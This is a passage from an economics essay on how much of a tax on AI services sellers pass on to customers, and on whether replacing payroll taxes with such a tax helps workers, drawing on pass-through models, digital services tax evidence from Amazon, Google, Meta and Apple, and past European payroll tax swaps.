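| Which half the government cuts | First year or two | After several years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employer's half | 0–0.3 | 0.15–0.6 |
| Worker's half | About 1 | About 1 |
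| Both halves equally | 0.5–0.65 | 0.6–0.8 |

The earlier example used 0.6, which suits an equal cut to both halves of the payroll tax but is too high in the short run if only employers receive the cut. Suppose AI sellers pass on their whole tax and employers keep any part of the cut they do not pay out in wages. With an equal cut, workers would end up between losing 10 cents and gaining 5 cents per dollar in the first year or two, and later between breaking even and gaining 20 cents. With a cut for employers only, workers would lose 30 to 60 cents at first and at best break even after several years. They would lose less if employers lowered their prices or if AI sellers could not raise theirs enough to pass on the whole tax.

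## How AI-performed work is priced, and what a tax does to the price

What workers gain from a swap depends on ρA, the rise in prices per dollar of AI tax, as well as on wages. Faivre and Cen warn that consumers, business customers and smaller firms may all bear part of a tax that AI companies legally owe. Much AI-performed work reaches consumers indirectly, because an AI company sells to a business and the business then sells something else to its own customers. The tax can raise the price at both stages, so

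ρA = ρ1 × ρ2,

where ρ1 is the rise in the business's AI bill per dollar of tax, and ρ2 is the rise in the business's own prices per dollar of extra cost. If the AI company passes on half of the tax and the business passes on 80% of its higher bill, customers pay 40 cents per dollar of tax.

### One support case, priced four ways

Suppose a company pays $5.00 in wages for each customer support case its staff resolve, or $5.38 with the employer's 7.65% payroll tax. An AI system can resolve the same case at a running cost of $1.00, and the government charges the AI seller a tax of 20 cents per case. This tax is heavy compared with current proposals. Weinberg's 10% surcharge on tokens would add only 5 cents if tokens made up half of the $1.00.

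If many AI sellers compete and all have the same running cost, the tax raises the price from $1.00 to $1.20. Sellers earn no margin that could absorb the tax, so ρ1 is 1.

Under human-cost pricing, a company that is the only seller of AI that can do the work charges just under the $5.38 that customers would otherwise pay staff. The seller cannot add the $0.20 tax to the price, because customers would go back to using staff at $5.58. Its margin instead falls from $4.38 to $4.18, and ρ1 is 0. Customers pay none of the tax, but the seller was already keeping almost all the savings from AI.

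Businesses do not all pay the same for support staff, and a seller may have to charge them all one price. Suppose the cost of a human-resolved case ranges evenly from $2 to $8 across businesses. A higher price earns more per case but loses the businesses with cheap staff, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The seller's best price is halfway between its running cost and the most that any business would pay:

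price = (1.00 + 8.00) / 2 = $4.50.

The tax raises the running cost to $1.20 and the price to $4.60, so ρ1 is 0.5. If human costs ranged only from $5.00 to $5.80, the seller would charge $5.00 and serve everyone, with or without the tax. Human-cost pricing therefore works best when customers have similar staff costs.

The fourth possibility is that businesses offer much more support when it becomes cheaper. If the number of cases always rises by 3% when the price falls by 1%, demand has a constant elasticity of 3, and the best price for a single seller is

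price = running cost × 3 / (3 − 1).

The price is therefore $1.50 before the tax and $1.80 after it. It rises by 30 cents because the seller adds a 50% margin to all its costs, including the tax. Human workers at $5.38 don't limit the price here, because the seller earns more by charging far less than that.

### The general formula

These results come from a theory of taxes and market power that Weyl and Fabinger (2013) set out in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*. If running costs per case are constant and competition does not weaken or strengthen as prices change, their formula simplifies to

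ρ1 = 1 / (1 + θk).

Here θ measures market power. It is 0 under perfect competition, 1 for a single seller, and 1/n for n identical sellers that each choose how much to supply. The shape of demand determines k, which is 1 if demand is a straight line and −1/ε if demand has constant elasticity ε. The table shows how much the 20-cent tax adds to the price.

| Demand | One seller | Four equal sellers | Perfect competition |
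|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight line | 10 cents | 16 cents | 20 cents |
| Constant elasticity of 3 | 30 cents | 22 cents | 20 cents |

Market power can therefore make the price rise smaller or larger than the tax. Economists often regard k as hard to estimate, but Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through tends to be low for practical products that save every buyer a similar amount, and high for niche products that a few people value far more than others do. AI that replaces standard office work resembles the first kind, so its pass-through would tend to be low, which favours the swap.

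The tax can do considerable harm even when ρ1 is low. A single seller loses about the full amount of a small tax in profit, and customers pay an additional ρ1 times the tax through higher prices. With straight-line demand, the 20-cent tax costs the seller about 20 cents per case and its customers another 10, although the government collects only 20. The extra loss occurs because the seller's price was already too high and the tax leads it to sell even less.

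### How a payroll tax cut lowers the price of AI

Under human-cost pricing, a cut in the employer's payroll tax can also lower the price of AI. If the rate falls by one percentage point to 6.65% and wages stay at $5.00, a human-resolved case costs $5.33 instead of $5.38, and the AI seller must lower its price by 5 cents to keep its customers. If the whole cut goes into higher wages, the human and AI cases both still cost $5.38. If the share that reaches wages is between 0.15 and 0.6, the previous section's long-run range, the AI price falls by 2 to 4 cents.

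Suppose businesses have 100 cases. AI can resolve 40, and people must resolve the other 60. The one-point payroll tax cut costs the government $3.00, so a revenue-neutral swap needs a tax of 7.5 cents on each AI case. Wages do not change.

- **Human-cost pricing:** businesses save 5 cents on all 100 cases, or $5.00. The AI seller loses $5.00, of which $3.00 is tax and $2.00 is lower prices.
- **Competition:** businesses save $3.00 on the cases that people resolve and pay $3.00 more for the AI cases, so they break even.

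When AI sellers set their prices against the cost of human labour, a cut in employers' payroll tax also lowers the price of AI work, on which no one owed payroll tax. Businesses therefore save more than the government gives up. The formula for workers' gain leaves this out, so it understates the benefit of the swap. A cut in the worker's half of the tax doesn't lower AI prices unless employers respond by offering lower wages.

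### A dominant supplier and the workers it displaces

The discussion so far has held the cost of human labour fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) instead model a country where that cost depends on how much AI it imports from one dominant foreign company. Firms in one sector can use the AI in place of less-skilled workers, who then have to find jobs in the rest of the economy. As the company sells more AI, more workers compete for those jobs and their wages fall.

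Lower wages limit what the supplier can charge, because any firm could drop the AI and hire workers at the new wage. If support pay fell from $5.00 to $4.00 per case, a firm could go back to using staff for $4.31 per case. If the AI also needed 50 cents of human supervision per case, the supplier could charge at most $3.81.

The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI work and an access fee that a firm pays just to use the system. A higher access fee leaves less room for the usage fee:

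highest usage fee = H × [F / (F + A)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − L.

H is the cost of doing the work with people at the new wages, L is the cost of the labour the AI still needs, A is the access fee, F is the firm's other fixed costs, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. With σ at 3, an access fee equal to 21% of other fixed costs would reduce the highest usage fee in the example from $3.81 to $3.41.

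The usage fee raises firms' running costs and therefore their prices. The access fee drives some firms out of the market, so customers have less choice. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically uses both fees and charges as much as firms will accept, whereas in textbook cases it keeps the usage fee low and takes its profit through the access fee. If the government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other.

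In the model, displaced workers can suffer a "double harm". They first lose when cheap AI arrives and their wages fall by more than they save as consumers. They can lose again when the supplier raises its price. The higher price doesn't help them compete with AI, as it normally would, because adoption is all or nothing for each firm. If the AI price rises from $2.00 to $3.00 while staff cost $4.31, AI is still cheaper, so no support worker gets a job back and everyone pays more for support.

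An AI tax could cause the same second harm if the supplier passed it on. But if the supplier already charged the most that firms would accept, it would have to pay the tax out of its own profit. Such a tax would keep in the country some of the money that otherwise goes abroad, though Athey and Scott Morton do not model one. Their assumption that all the profit leaves the country fits the United States less well, because several leading AI companies are based there. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that it may still be a useful approximation where profits are not widely shared.

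In some jobs, the price of AI may set wages rather than the reverse. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume that AI and some workers are perfect substitutes, so an employer will pay a person no more than the AI costs. If AI resolved a support case for $1.00, a worker could earn at most 93 cents for the same case, because the employer's payroll tax would bring the total to $1.00. A 20-cent AI tax would raise that limit to $1.11. A cut in the employer's payroll tax would also go entirely into wages. Few people would accept such low pay, though, and many displaced workers in the model move to other tasks. A monopoly AI seller in the model slows the fall in these workers' wages by charging more, but it also reduces total output.

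### How high AI markups could be

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, put numbers on the prices that a single AI company would set. They start from a standard rule for a seller that maximises profit:

(price − running cost) / price = 1 / ε,

where ε is the elasticity of demand for the seller's product. In their model, AI produces the same output as the workers in a given occupation and competes with those who stay in it. If AI supplies q and the remaining workers supply n, the elasticity that the company faces is

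ε = σ × (q + n) / q,

where σ is the elasticity of demand for the work as a whole. At first, competition from workers makes demand for the AI more elastic and keeps the markup down. As workers leave, ε falls towards σ and the markup rises.

Lehr and Restrepo set σ at 3, assume that AI does the work at half the human cost, and let 4% of workers leave the occupation each year. The profit-maximising markup over running cost is then about 32% at first and 50% in the long run. At first, the AI therefore sells for roughly a third less than the human work it replaces. The company earns more this way than by matching the human cost, because the lower price brings in enough new business to make up for the smaller markup.

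Their equations give a starting price of about $1.48 for the support case, where the running cost is $1.00 and the human cost is $5.38. The 20-cent tax would add about 28 cents to the price at first and 30 cents once the workers had left. If four equal companies competed, the long-run markup would fall from 50% to about 9%, and the tax would add 22 cents.

Later work by Lehr and Restrepo is unfavourable to AI taxes, although Restrepo co-wrote the study with Acemoglu and Manera that supporters of a swap often cite. Lehr and Restrepo argue that a company with market power already restricts the use of AI by charging high prices, which protects workers at consumers' expense. A tax would raise those prices further while giving workers only modest extra protection. They estimate that a government concerned equally with welfare and stable wages would want AI to sell at 7% above running cost where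 it replaces the lowest-paid workers, and at less than 1% above where it replaces the highest-paid. Both figures fall to zero over time, and the company's own markup exceeds them from the start.

This argument is strongest when the elasticity of demand is constant, because prices then rise by more than the tax. Lehr and Restrepo also do not consider using the revenue to cut payroll taxes. They acknowledge that competition among AI companies would strengthen the case for protecting workers, because prices would be closer to cost. Restrepo and Korinek are both members of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

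### A charge per token or a percentage of revenue

Under perfect competition, it makes no difference to the price whether the government collects a given amount as a fixed charge or as a percentage of sales. Under market power it does. Adachi and Fabinger (2017), in *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition*, show that a seller with running cost c, a fixed charge t per unit and a percentage tax v sets its price as if its running cost were

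(c + t) / (1 − v).

The fixed charge adds its full amount to the cost. The percentage tax only scales up the running cost. If c and t are both zero, the percentage tax works like a tax on profit and does not change the profit-maximising price. The table compares a 20-cent charge per case with a percentage tax that collects about the same amount per case.

| AI seller | Price before tax | With 20-cent charge | With percentage tax |
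|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Many competing sellers | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.20 (16.7% tax) |
| One seller, constant elasticity of 3 | $1.50 | $1.80 | $1.70 (11.8% tax) |
| One seller, human costs from $2 to $8 | $4.50 | $4.60 | $4.52 (4.4% tax) |
| Same seller, but running cost of 2 cents | $4.01 | $4.11 | $4.01 (5% tax) |

For a small new tax, Adachi and Fabinger's result means that

percentage-tax pass-through = (running cost / price) × fixed-charge pass-through.

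Sellers with higher margins pass on less of a percentage tax, and the tax also collects more from them. A revenue tax of 3%, the starting rate in Casar's bill, would raise 16 cents on a support case sold at $5.38 and 3 cents on one sold at $1.00.

Running costs are closer to zero for some AI products than for others. Lehr and Restrepo note that the computing and energy costs of AI are significant and have grown as companies build larger models. The last row of the table therefore more closely describes a finished service that uses few tokens but sells for nearly as much as human work. It doesn't fit a leading model that reasons at length before answering as well.

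A fixed charge per token would also raise the prices of cheap models by a larger percentage than those of expensive ones. According to *Beyond Questions* (2026), a million output tokens cost 17 cents for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and $5.00 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in September and October 2026. If sellers passed it on in full, a charge of 20 cents per million tokens would more than double the price of GPT-OSS-120B and raise that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 4%. The price of DeepSeek V3.2, which was 42 cents, would rise by 48%, although the model scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the study's knowledge test. A fixed charge would therefore shift buyers from cheap models towards expensive ones, while a percentage tax would leave the relative prices of competitively sold models unchanged.

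The best-known proposals use percentages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, define a token tax as a percentage of the price the AI company bills. They would tax only final use, so the support case would owe nothing because a business buys it. They list the tax's pass-through as a question economists still need to model. Athey and Scott Morton's analysis suggests that a supplier could reduce what it owes by lowering its taxed price per token and raising an untaxed access fee. A tax on all AI revenue would cover both the token price and the access fee.

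### From the business to its customers

When the business's AI bill rises, its pricing determines how much of the increase customers pay. If its competitors use the same AI, they all face the same extra cost and pass nearly all of it on to customers, so ρ2 is close to 1. If only some firms use AI, those that do may have to accept lower profits.

Economists make different assumptions about this stage. Athey and Scott Morton assume that firms add a constant percentage to their costs, so ρ2 is above 1 (1.5 when σ is 3). Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, let the markup vary. In their model, large firms adopt AI first, and when AI becomes cheaper they keep part of the saving as a higher markup. By the same reasoning, a tax that made AI more expensive would reduce their markups, and ρ2 would be below 1.

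American data are consistent with this second view. Firooz and colleagues measure AI use by the share of job adverts that ask for AI skills. In industries where that share grew one standard deviation faster, markups grew about 5% more between 2010 and 2018, and about 4% more between 2019 and 2025. This is a correlation, and firms with rising markups may have had more money to spend on AI. The best policy in their model is a subsidy of about 3% of revenue for firms that use AI, because market power keeps AI use too low.

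A business that absorbs half of a cost increase will probably also keep half of a payroll tax saving, so ρP should change along with ρ2. The table shows workers' gain per dollar swapped when both are applied to the earlier illustrative values, in which 60% of the payroll tax cut reaches wages and workers make 60% of purchases.

| How the AI seller sets its price | ρ1 | Business passes on all cost changes | Business passes on half |
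|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-cost pricing | 0 | 84 cents | 72 cents |
| One seller, straight-line demand | 0.5 | 54 cents | 57 cents |
| Competition | 1 | 24 cents | 42 cents |
| One seller, constant elasticity of 3 | 1.5 | −6 cents | 27 cents |

Whether workers lose depends more on how the AI seller sets its price than on how the business sets its own. Workers lose only if the AI seller raises its price by more than the tax and the business passes the whole increase on to its customers.

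### Which case fits which market in 2026

The market for open-weight models comes closest to perfect competition, because many companies can sell access to the same model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) names DeepInfra, Fireworks, Cerebras and Groq among these sellers, and reports that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, an online post, finds that DeepInfra charges similar prices for models of similar size, as it would if prices followed running costs. Sellers have little margin to absorb a tax, so ρ1 should be close to 1. A business that runs an open model on its own computers would avoid the tax unless the law also covered self-hosting.

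The market for leading models is harder to classify because a few sellers dominate it, but none can rely on keeping its position. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. In a typical week, the ten largest model versions earn 88% of paid revenue. Yet a leading version loses half of its revenue share within 12 weeks, and newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of that loss. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in these data and probably switch more slowly.

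Sellers of leading models still have some power over prices. Open models are much cheaper, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage from Demirer and colleagues that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Fradkin (2025) finds in *Demand for LLMs* that many applications use several models at once, which suggests that the models have different strengths. But most firms still do most of their work with one model, according to Demirer and colleagues.

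Estimates of how buyers respond to price are a limited guide to how a tax would change prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That figure compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it does not show how use would change if one seller raised its price. Demirer and colleagues estimate short-run elasticities just above 1. If a single seller faced a constant elasticity of 1.1, it would charge 11 times its running cost and raise its price by $11 for each dollar of tax. Sellers probably charge less than this because they expect high prices to drive buyers away over time, or because they want to win customers.

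The next-best alternative to a leading AI model is usually another AI model, not a person. Suppose a rival charges its running cost of $1.00 per support case, and customers think the leading model is worth 60 cents more, so its seller can charge $1.60. If the 20-cent tax applies to both, the rival's price rises to $1.20 and the leading seller can charge $1.80, passing on the whole tax despite its large margin. If the rival avoids the tax, perhaps because customers can run its model themselves, the leading seller has to keep its price at $1.60 and absorb the tax. A broad AI tax is harder to avoid than a narrow one, but sellers can also pass more of it on to customers.

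Human-cost pricing is most plausible for finished services, such as resolved support cases or translated pages. The seller charges for a result that the customer used to buy from workers, and both sides know roughly what that cost. There is much less evidence on these prices than on token prices, because OpenRouter records what developers pay for models, not what their customers pay for finished work. A new service can buy the same models as an established one, so high margins should attract rivals unless customer data, long contracts or switching costs keep them out.

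| AI market | What limits the price | Plausible ρ1 for a broad tax |
|---|---|---:|
| Open-weight models | Other hosts with similar costs | About 1 |
| Leading models | Rival AI models | 0.5–1.5, probably near 1 |
| Finished services with few rivals | The cost of human workers | 0–0.5 |
| Finished services with many rivals | Other AI services | About 1 |

These ranges are for a charge per unit of AI work. A percentage tax would affect prices less wherever sellers earn large margins. The ranges also hold only if sellers stay in business and keep developing new models. A developer has to keep releasing better models to hold its market share, and a tax that cuts into its margin could leave less money for developing them.

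Competition may move finished services from the third row of the table to the fourth. If rivals drove the price of a support case down from $5.38 to $1.00, the seller would pass on the whole 20-cent tax instead of absorbing it. Customers would then pay $1.20, still $4.18 less than before.

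## How sellers have responded to taxes on digital services and to changes in AI costs

No country has yet had a broad AI tax whose effects economists could measure. The closest precedent is the digital services tax (DST), which several governments charge on technology companies' revenue from local users. Like the revenue charge in Casar's bill, a DST takes a small percentage of sales, usually 2 to 5 percent, and applies only to big companies. Governments introduced these taxes because companies such as Google and Amazon paid little profit tax in the countries where their customers lived. The companies have passed much of the cost on to those customers.

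### Surcharges on advertisers, sellers and app developers

Google's *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges* lists the charges it adds to advertisers' bills for ads shown in certain countries. Meta absorbed digital services taxes for years. It then told advertisers they would owe "location fees" from July 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe's Digital Taxes* (2026). The table uses rates from a marketing agency's guide, *Google's Fees for International Ads Explained* (2026).

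| Country | Tax rate | Google's charge, November 2026 | Meta's charge, from July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Google adds a 2% charge to ads in France, so an advertiser that buys $100 worth of ads pays $102. If the $2 charge also counts as taxable revenue, Google owes $3.06 in tax and recovers about 65% of it. Google plans to raise the charge to 3% in January 2027, more than seven years after France passed the tax. Like Meta's decision, Google's plan suggests that a company may absorb a tax at first and pass it on later.

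Amazon raised its fees for independent sellers in Britain by 2% in September 2020, PYMNTS reported. Amazon said of the French digital services tax, "we had no choice but to pass it down to selling partners," according to Tax Notes. IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax* reports that eBay declined to pass on the British tax.

Tsai (2020), in *App Store Foreign Tax Changes*, quotes Apple's announcement that app prices would rise in Turkey but stay the same in Britain, France and Italy. In those three countries, Apple instead reduced what developers received from each sale.

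A surcharge does not prove that the customer bears the tax. Google sells most of its ads by auction. If a click is worth $1.00 to an advertiser and Google adds 2%, the advertiser can lower its bid to about 98 cents and still pay $1.00 in total. Google then collects no more than before and bears the tax itself. Advertisers may not lower their bids by the full amount, though, partly because Google leaves the surcharge out of the cost figures in its campaign reports.

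*Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), cites a model in which advertising platforms with negligible operating costs bear a percentage tax themselves, like the seller with almost no running costs in the previous section. Other models with competing platforms give different results. The surcharges alone do not show who bears the tax, because they do not show what happened to the underlying ad prices.

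### What Amazon's sellers and their customers paid

The best measurements come from Amazon. In *Navigating the Amazon*, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025) followed digital services taxes (DSTs) from Amazon to independent sellers and then to shoppers. They first collected the fees Amazon charged sellers to store, pack and deliver goods between December 2017 and February 2022. They compared France, Italy, Spain and Britain, which all introduced a DST in that period, with Germany, which did not.

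On average, each percentage point of digital services tax raised Amazon's fees by 0.5%, so sellers bore about half the tax at this stage. This average gives more weight to fees that apply to more products. Without the weighting, the increase roughly matched the tax. A later version of the study, Langenmayr and Muddasani's *Navigating the Amazon* (2026), finds that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full tax in most countries.

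The 2025 version compares the prices shoppers paid for identical products sold by independent sellers and by Amazon itself. Amazon owes the tax on the fees it collects from sellers but not on its own sales. The study covers the year before and the year after each tax began. The last column of the table gives the price pass-through.

| Country | Tax rate | Rise in Amazon's fees | Rise in sellers' prices | Price rise per euro or pound of tax (95% range) |
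|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| France | 3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.1–2.3 |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6% (not significant) | 0.8% | 0.2–1.1 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.7–2.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 1.3–2.7 |

For a typical French product, the tax came to about 23 cents, and the price before VAT rose by 25 to 53 cents. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers may have rounded up to prices such as €21.49 or €21.99. Amazon may also have raised its commissions, which do not appear in the data and which the researchers assume to be 15%.

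The British fee increase is too large to attribute to the tax alone. Amazon announced a charge of only 2%, and the tax began in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting deliveries. But if Amazon raised its own prices when its sellers raised theirs, the comparison would understate the effect on shoppers.

With the earlier illustrative values, workers lose from a swap if ρA is above 1.4. The French range includes 1.4, and the Spanish range is entirely above it. But rounding matters most when a tax is worth a few cents per item, so ratios well above 1 may not apply to a larger AI tax. It is safer to infer full pass-through from these results.

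Italy was the exception. Amazon had less than 18% of online sales there in 2020, compared with 22% in Spain and 36% in Germany, and the number of independent sellers on its Italian site grew after the tax began. Langenmayr and Muddasani think Amazon may have absorbed the tax to attract sellers. An AI company trying to win customers might also absorb a tax, at least until its market position was secure.

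A digital services tax also leaves out smaller competitors, which should make it harder for large companies to raise prices. In Britain, only 18 business groups paid the tax in its first year, and five of them paid about 90% of it, yet Amazon still raised its fees. A broad AI tax would also cover smaller competitors, so it should be easier to pass on.

The other evidence is weaker. Before France introduced its digital services tax, an impact assessment predicted that consumers would bear 55% of the burden, businesses using the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies 5%. Hebous and colleagues find that countries import fewer digital services, relative to other services, after adopting a digital services tax. This suggests that the taxes make those services more expensive for local customers, but it doesn't show how much of the burden those customers bear.

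### Changes in AI prices

AI companies have often changed their prices without a special tax. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%, to $8 per million output tokens, after finding cheaper ways to run it. That November, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, a third of the price of Claude Opus 4.1. Customers received much of the benefit of cheaper AI in these cases, but we can't tell how much the companies kept without figures for their running costs.

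Some prices rose; for example, Anthropic introduced Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $5 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for Claude Haiku 3.5. *Beyond Questions* reports that the newer model still cost $5 a year later. Because Haiku 4.5 was also a better model, the price difference does not measure how Anthropic would respond to a higher cost.

A company can also pass on a higher cost without changing its advertised price. Cursor, a coding tool that runs on models from several AI companies, used to include 500 requests a month in its $20 plan. Requests became more expensive for Cursor as newer models used more tokens on each one. In June 2025 it replaced the fixed allowance with $20 worth of use at the model companies' prices. If the average request cost 8 cents, a customer would get 250 requests for $20 instead of 500, which doubles the price per request.

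AI sellers could respond to a tax in the same way, by tightening usage limits or directing customers to cheaper models. A study that tracked only subscription prices would then miss some of the burden on customers.

Prices for finished work may move less than prices for tokens. When Intercom, a customer service software company, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each support case Fin resolved. It still charged 99 cents in 2025, though models of a given ability had become much cheaper. Intercom may have kept the savings or spent them on stronger models that could resolve more cases, but the price alone is not enough to tell which.

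### Who keeps the savings in professional services

There is much less evidence on whether clients of law, accounting and translation firms pay less when AI cuts costs. The answer may depend partly on how a firm charges. Suppose a contract review takes a lawyer ten hours at $300 an hour, and AI reduces this to six hours while adding $50 in AI costs. A firm that bills by the hour and adds the AI as an expense would charge $1,850 instead of $3,000. A firm with a fixed fee could still charge $3,000 and keep the saving until clients negotiated a lower fee or a rival undercut it.

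A 10% AI tax would add $5 to the cost of the review. The first firm would probably list the $5 with its other expenses. The second firm could easily absorb it, but its client would already be paying $1,150 more than the first firm's client. As with human-cost pricing, the second firm's client would avoid the tax but gain little from AI.

Even a seller with a large margin may pass a tax on to its customers. Google and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, and both added surcharges for digital services taxes.

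Businesses can keep much of the saving from a tax cut. France cut VAT on restaurant meals from 19.6% to 5.5% in 2009. Youssef Benzarti and Dorian Carloni found that restaurant owners gained the most and customers got only a limited benefit. A fall in AI costs differs from a tax cut because it can also attract new firms that offer lower prices.

### Prices respond more to tax rises than to tax cuts

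Finland cut VAT on hairdressing from 22% to 8% in 2007 and raised it from 9% to 23% in 2012. Benzarti, Carloni, Harju and Kosonen, whose work Langenmayr and Muddasani cite, found that prices responded about twice as strongly to the rise as to the cut. The difference lasted for several years. VAT changes across the European Union between 1996 and 2015 showed a similar pattern.

Businesses varied widely in how much of a tax change they passed on to customers. Langenmayr and Muddasani also cite research in which some restaurants in Finland and Sweden passed on a VAT cut in full, while others did not change their prices at all. In the Finnish hairdressing study, businesses with low profit margins were more likely to respond unequally to VAT increases and cuts.

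This is a problem for replacing payroll taxes with an AI tax, because AI sellers could quickly add the new tax to their prices, while employers whose payroll taxes fell might cut theirs by only half as much as assumed in the formula. The table shows workers' gain per dollar of payroll tax replaced if AI sellers pass on the whole tax, workers make 60% of purchases, and lower investment does not reduce wages.

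| Share of the payroll tax cut that reaches wages (φ) | Employers pass on all of their saving | Employers pass on half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 24 cents | 12 cents |
| 0.3 | 12 cents | −9 cents |
| 0.15 | 6 cents | −20 cents |

Workers still gain from a cut in both halves of the payroll tax, because most of the money reaches them as pay. If only employers receive the cut, φ is lower, and slow price cuts can turn a small gain into a loss. This calculation is inferred from VAT, and businesses may treat a payroll tax cut differently because VAT applies directly to each sale, while payroll tax is part of a firm's general costs.

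Separate surcharges seem to fall more reliably when the tax does. Google stopped charging its 2.5% Canadian fee in July 2025, after Canada abandoned its digital services tax. *Google’s Fees for International Ads Explained* reports that Google's Turkish charge fell from 7% to 4.5% in January 2026, when Turkey cut its tax from 7.5% to 5%. Apple also gave developers a larger share of app sales in Italy after a change in the Italian tax in 2021, according to Digital Trends.

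When sellers list a tax as a separate charge, customers can compare the charge with the official tax rate and complain if it remains after the tax ends. They cannot check a payroll tax cut this way, because a restaurant bill does not show how much of the price covers the cook's payroll tax. If an AI tax replaced payroll taxes, customers might therefore see an exact charge for the AI tax but have no way to tell whether businesses had passed on their payroll tax savings.

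### Can the law stop sellers from raising prices?

In 2021, Maryland enacted a digital advertising tax on companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue, at rates from 2.5% to 10%. The state also tried to keep customers from seeing the cost by barring companies from passing the tax on through a "separate fee, surcharge, or line-item".

In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this bar violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by stopping companies from telling customers truthfully how the tax affected their bills. Under the bar, the court wrote, companies that passed on the tax "must do so in silence" (reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Law Barring Disclosure Of Costs Of Internet Advertising Is Unconstitutional*, 2025). A lower court then permanently blocked Maryland from enforcing the bar against members of the business groups that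 had sued, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. Lierman*.

Even a valid ban on separate tax fees would not have prevented higher prices. A company could not have charged an advertiser $100 plus a $5 tax fee, but it could have charged $105. Justia's *Tax Law Opinion Summaries* explains that the law left companies free to recover the tax in ways that did not appear as a separate item, and both sides in the case agreed on this. Such a ban could even harm customers later, because a hidden price increase is harder to challenge if the government cuts the tax.

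A similar ban in a federal AI tax would probably face the same objection, because the First Amendment also applies to Congress. Casar's plan would levy his tax "on AI providers, not consumers," but it would not limit what providers charged. Amazon, Google and Apple also owed the digital services taxes themselves, but they passed them on to sellers, advertisers and developers.

A year after the Fourth Circuit's decision, the Maryland Tax Court ruled against the tax itself in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026). It found that the tax violated two parts of the Constitution and a federal law against state taxes that single out online commerce. Maryland taxed online advertising but had no statewide tax on similar ads in newspapers or on television. The ruling does not bind other states. Observers expect Maryland to appeal, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings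 Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

State AI taxes could face a similar challenge if they applied to online AI services but not to the same work done by people. An Arizona court gave states some support when it allowed a tax on ADP's online payroll software, although the company's earlier manual payroll service had been untaxed. The court reasoned that the tax treatment changed because ADP had automated the work, not because it delivered the service online. The Maryland judges found that case too different from theirs, which concerned online advertising, to help the state. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a national tax, because the federal law restricts only states and local governments.

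Direct price controls can limit how much of a tax sellers pass on to buyers. French and Spanish law lets publishers set the price of new books and allows shops only small discounts. Langenmayr and Muddasani found that the digital services taxes did not raise book prices in those countries, although they raised the prices of other goods. In Britain, which does not fix book prices, the prices of books and other goods rose by similar amounts. Italy also fixes book prices, but they found no difference there between price changes for books and for other products, perhaps because Italian prices rose so little overall.

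Controlling AI prices would be harder than controlling book prices, because an AI service can change every month, while a new book is the same product all year. If the government froze the price of a $20 subscription, the seller could reduce the amount of use it included. If it froze the price per token, the seller could add an access fee, as a monopolist does in Athey and Scott Morton's model when the government caps its usage fee. To stop sellers from passing the tax on to customers, a regulator would have to control the quality of the service and every related fee as well as the advertised price.

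## Earlier swaps that cut payroll taxes

Germany, Britain and Italy have each used another tax to pay for lower payroll contributions, though none of them taxed machines. The energy taxes in Germany and Britain are the closest parallels to an AI tax, because businesses use both energy and AI to produce other things.

| Swap | New tax | Contribution cut | What happened to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
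| Germany, 1999–2003 | Higher fuel taxes and a new electricity tax | 1.7 points of pension contributions, half for workers and half for employers | Still in place, but worth 1.2 points by 2019 |
| Britain, 2001 | Tax on business energy | 0.3 points, for employers only | Followed by a one-point rise in 2003 |
| Germany, 2007 | VAT rise from 16% to 19% | 2.3 points of unemployment contributions, one of them funded by VAT | Rate still far below its 2006 level |
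| Italy, 1998 | IRAP, a tax on value added | Health contributions abolished | Permanent employees' pay exempt from IRAP since 2015 |

### Germany's energy taxes

Between 1999 and 2003, Germany raised the tax on petrol and diesel by 15.35 cents a litre in five steps. It also raised taxes on heating fuels and introduced an electricity tax, which reached 2.05 cents per kilowatt-hour. These changes raised €18.7 billion in 2003, of which €16.1 billion went to the public pension scheme (Knigge and Görlach, *Die Ökologische Steuerreform*, 2005). Without that money, the pension contribution rate would have been 1.7 percentage points higher.

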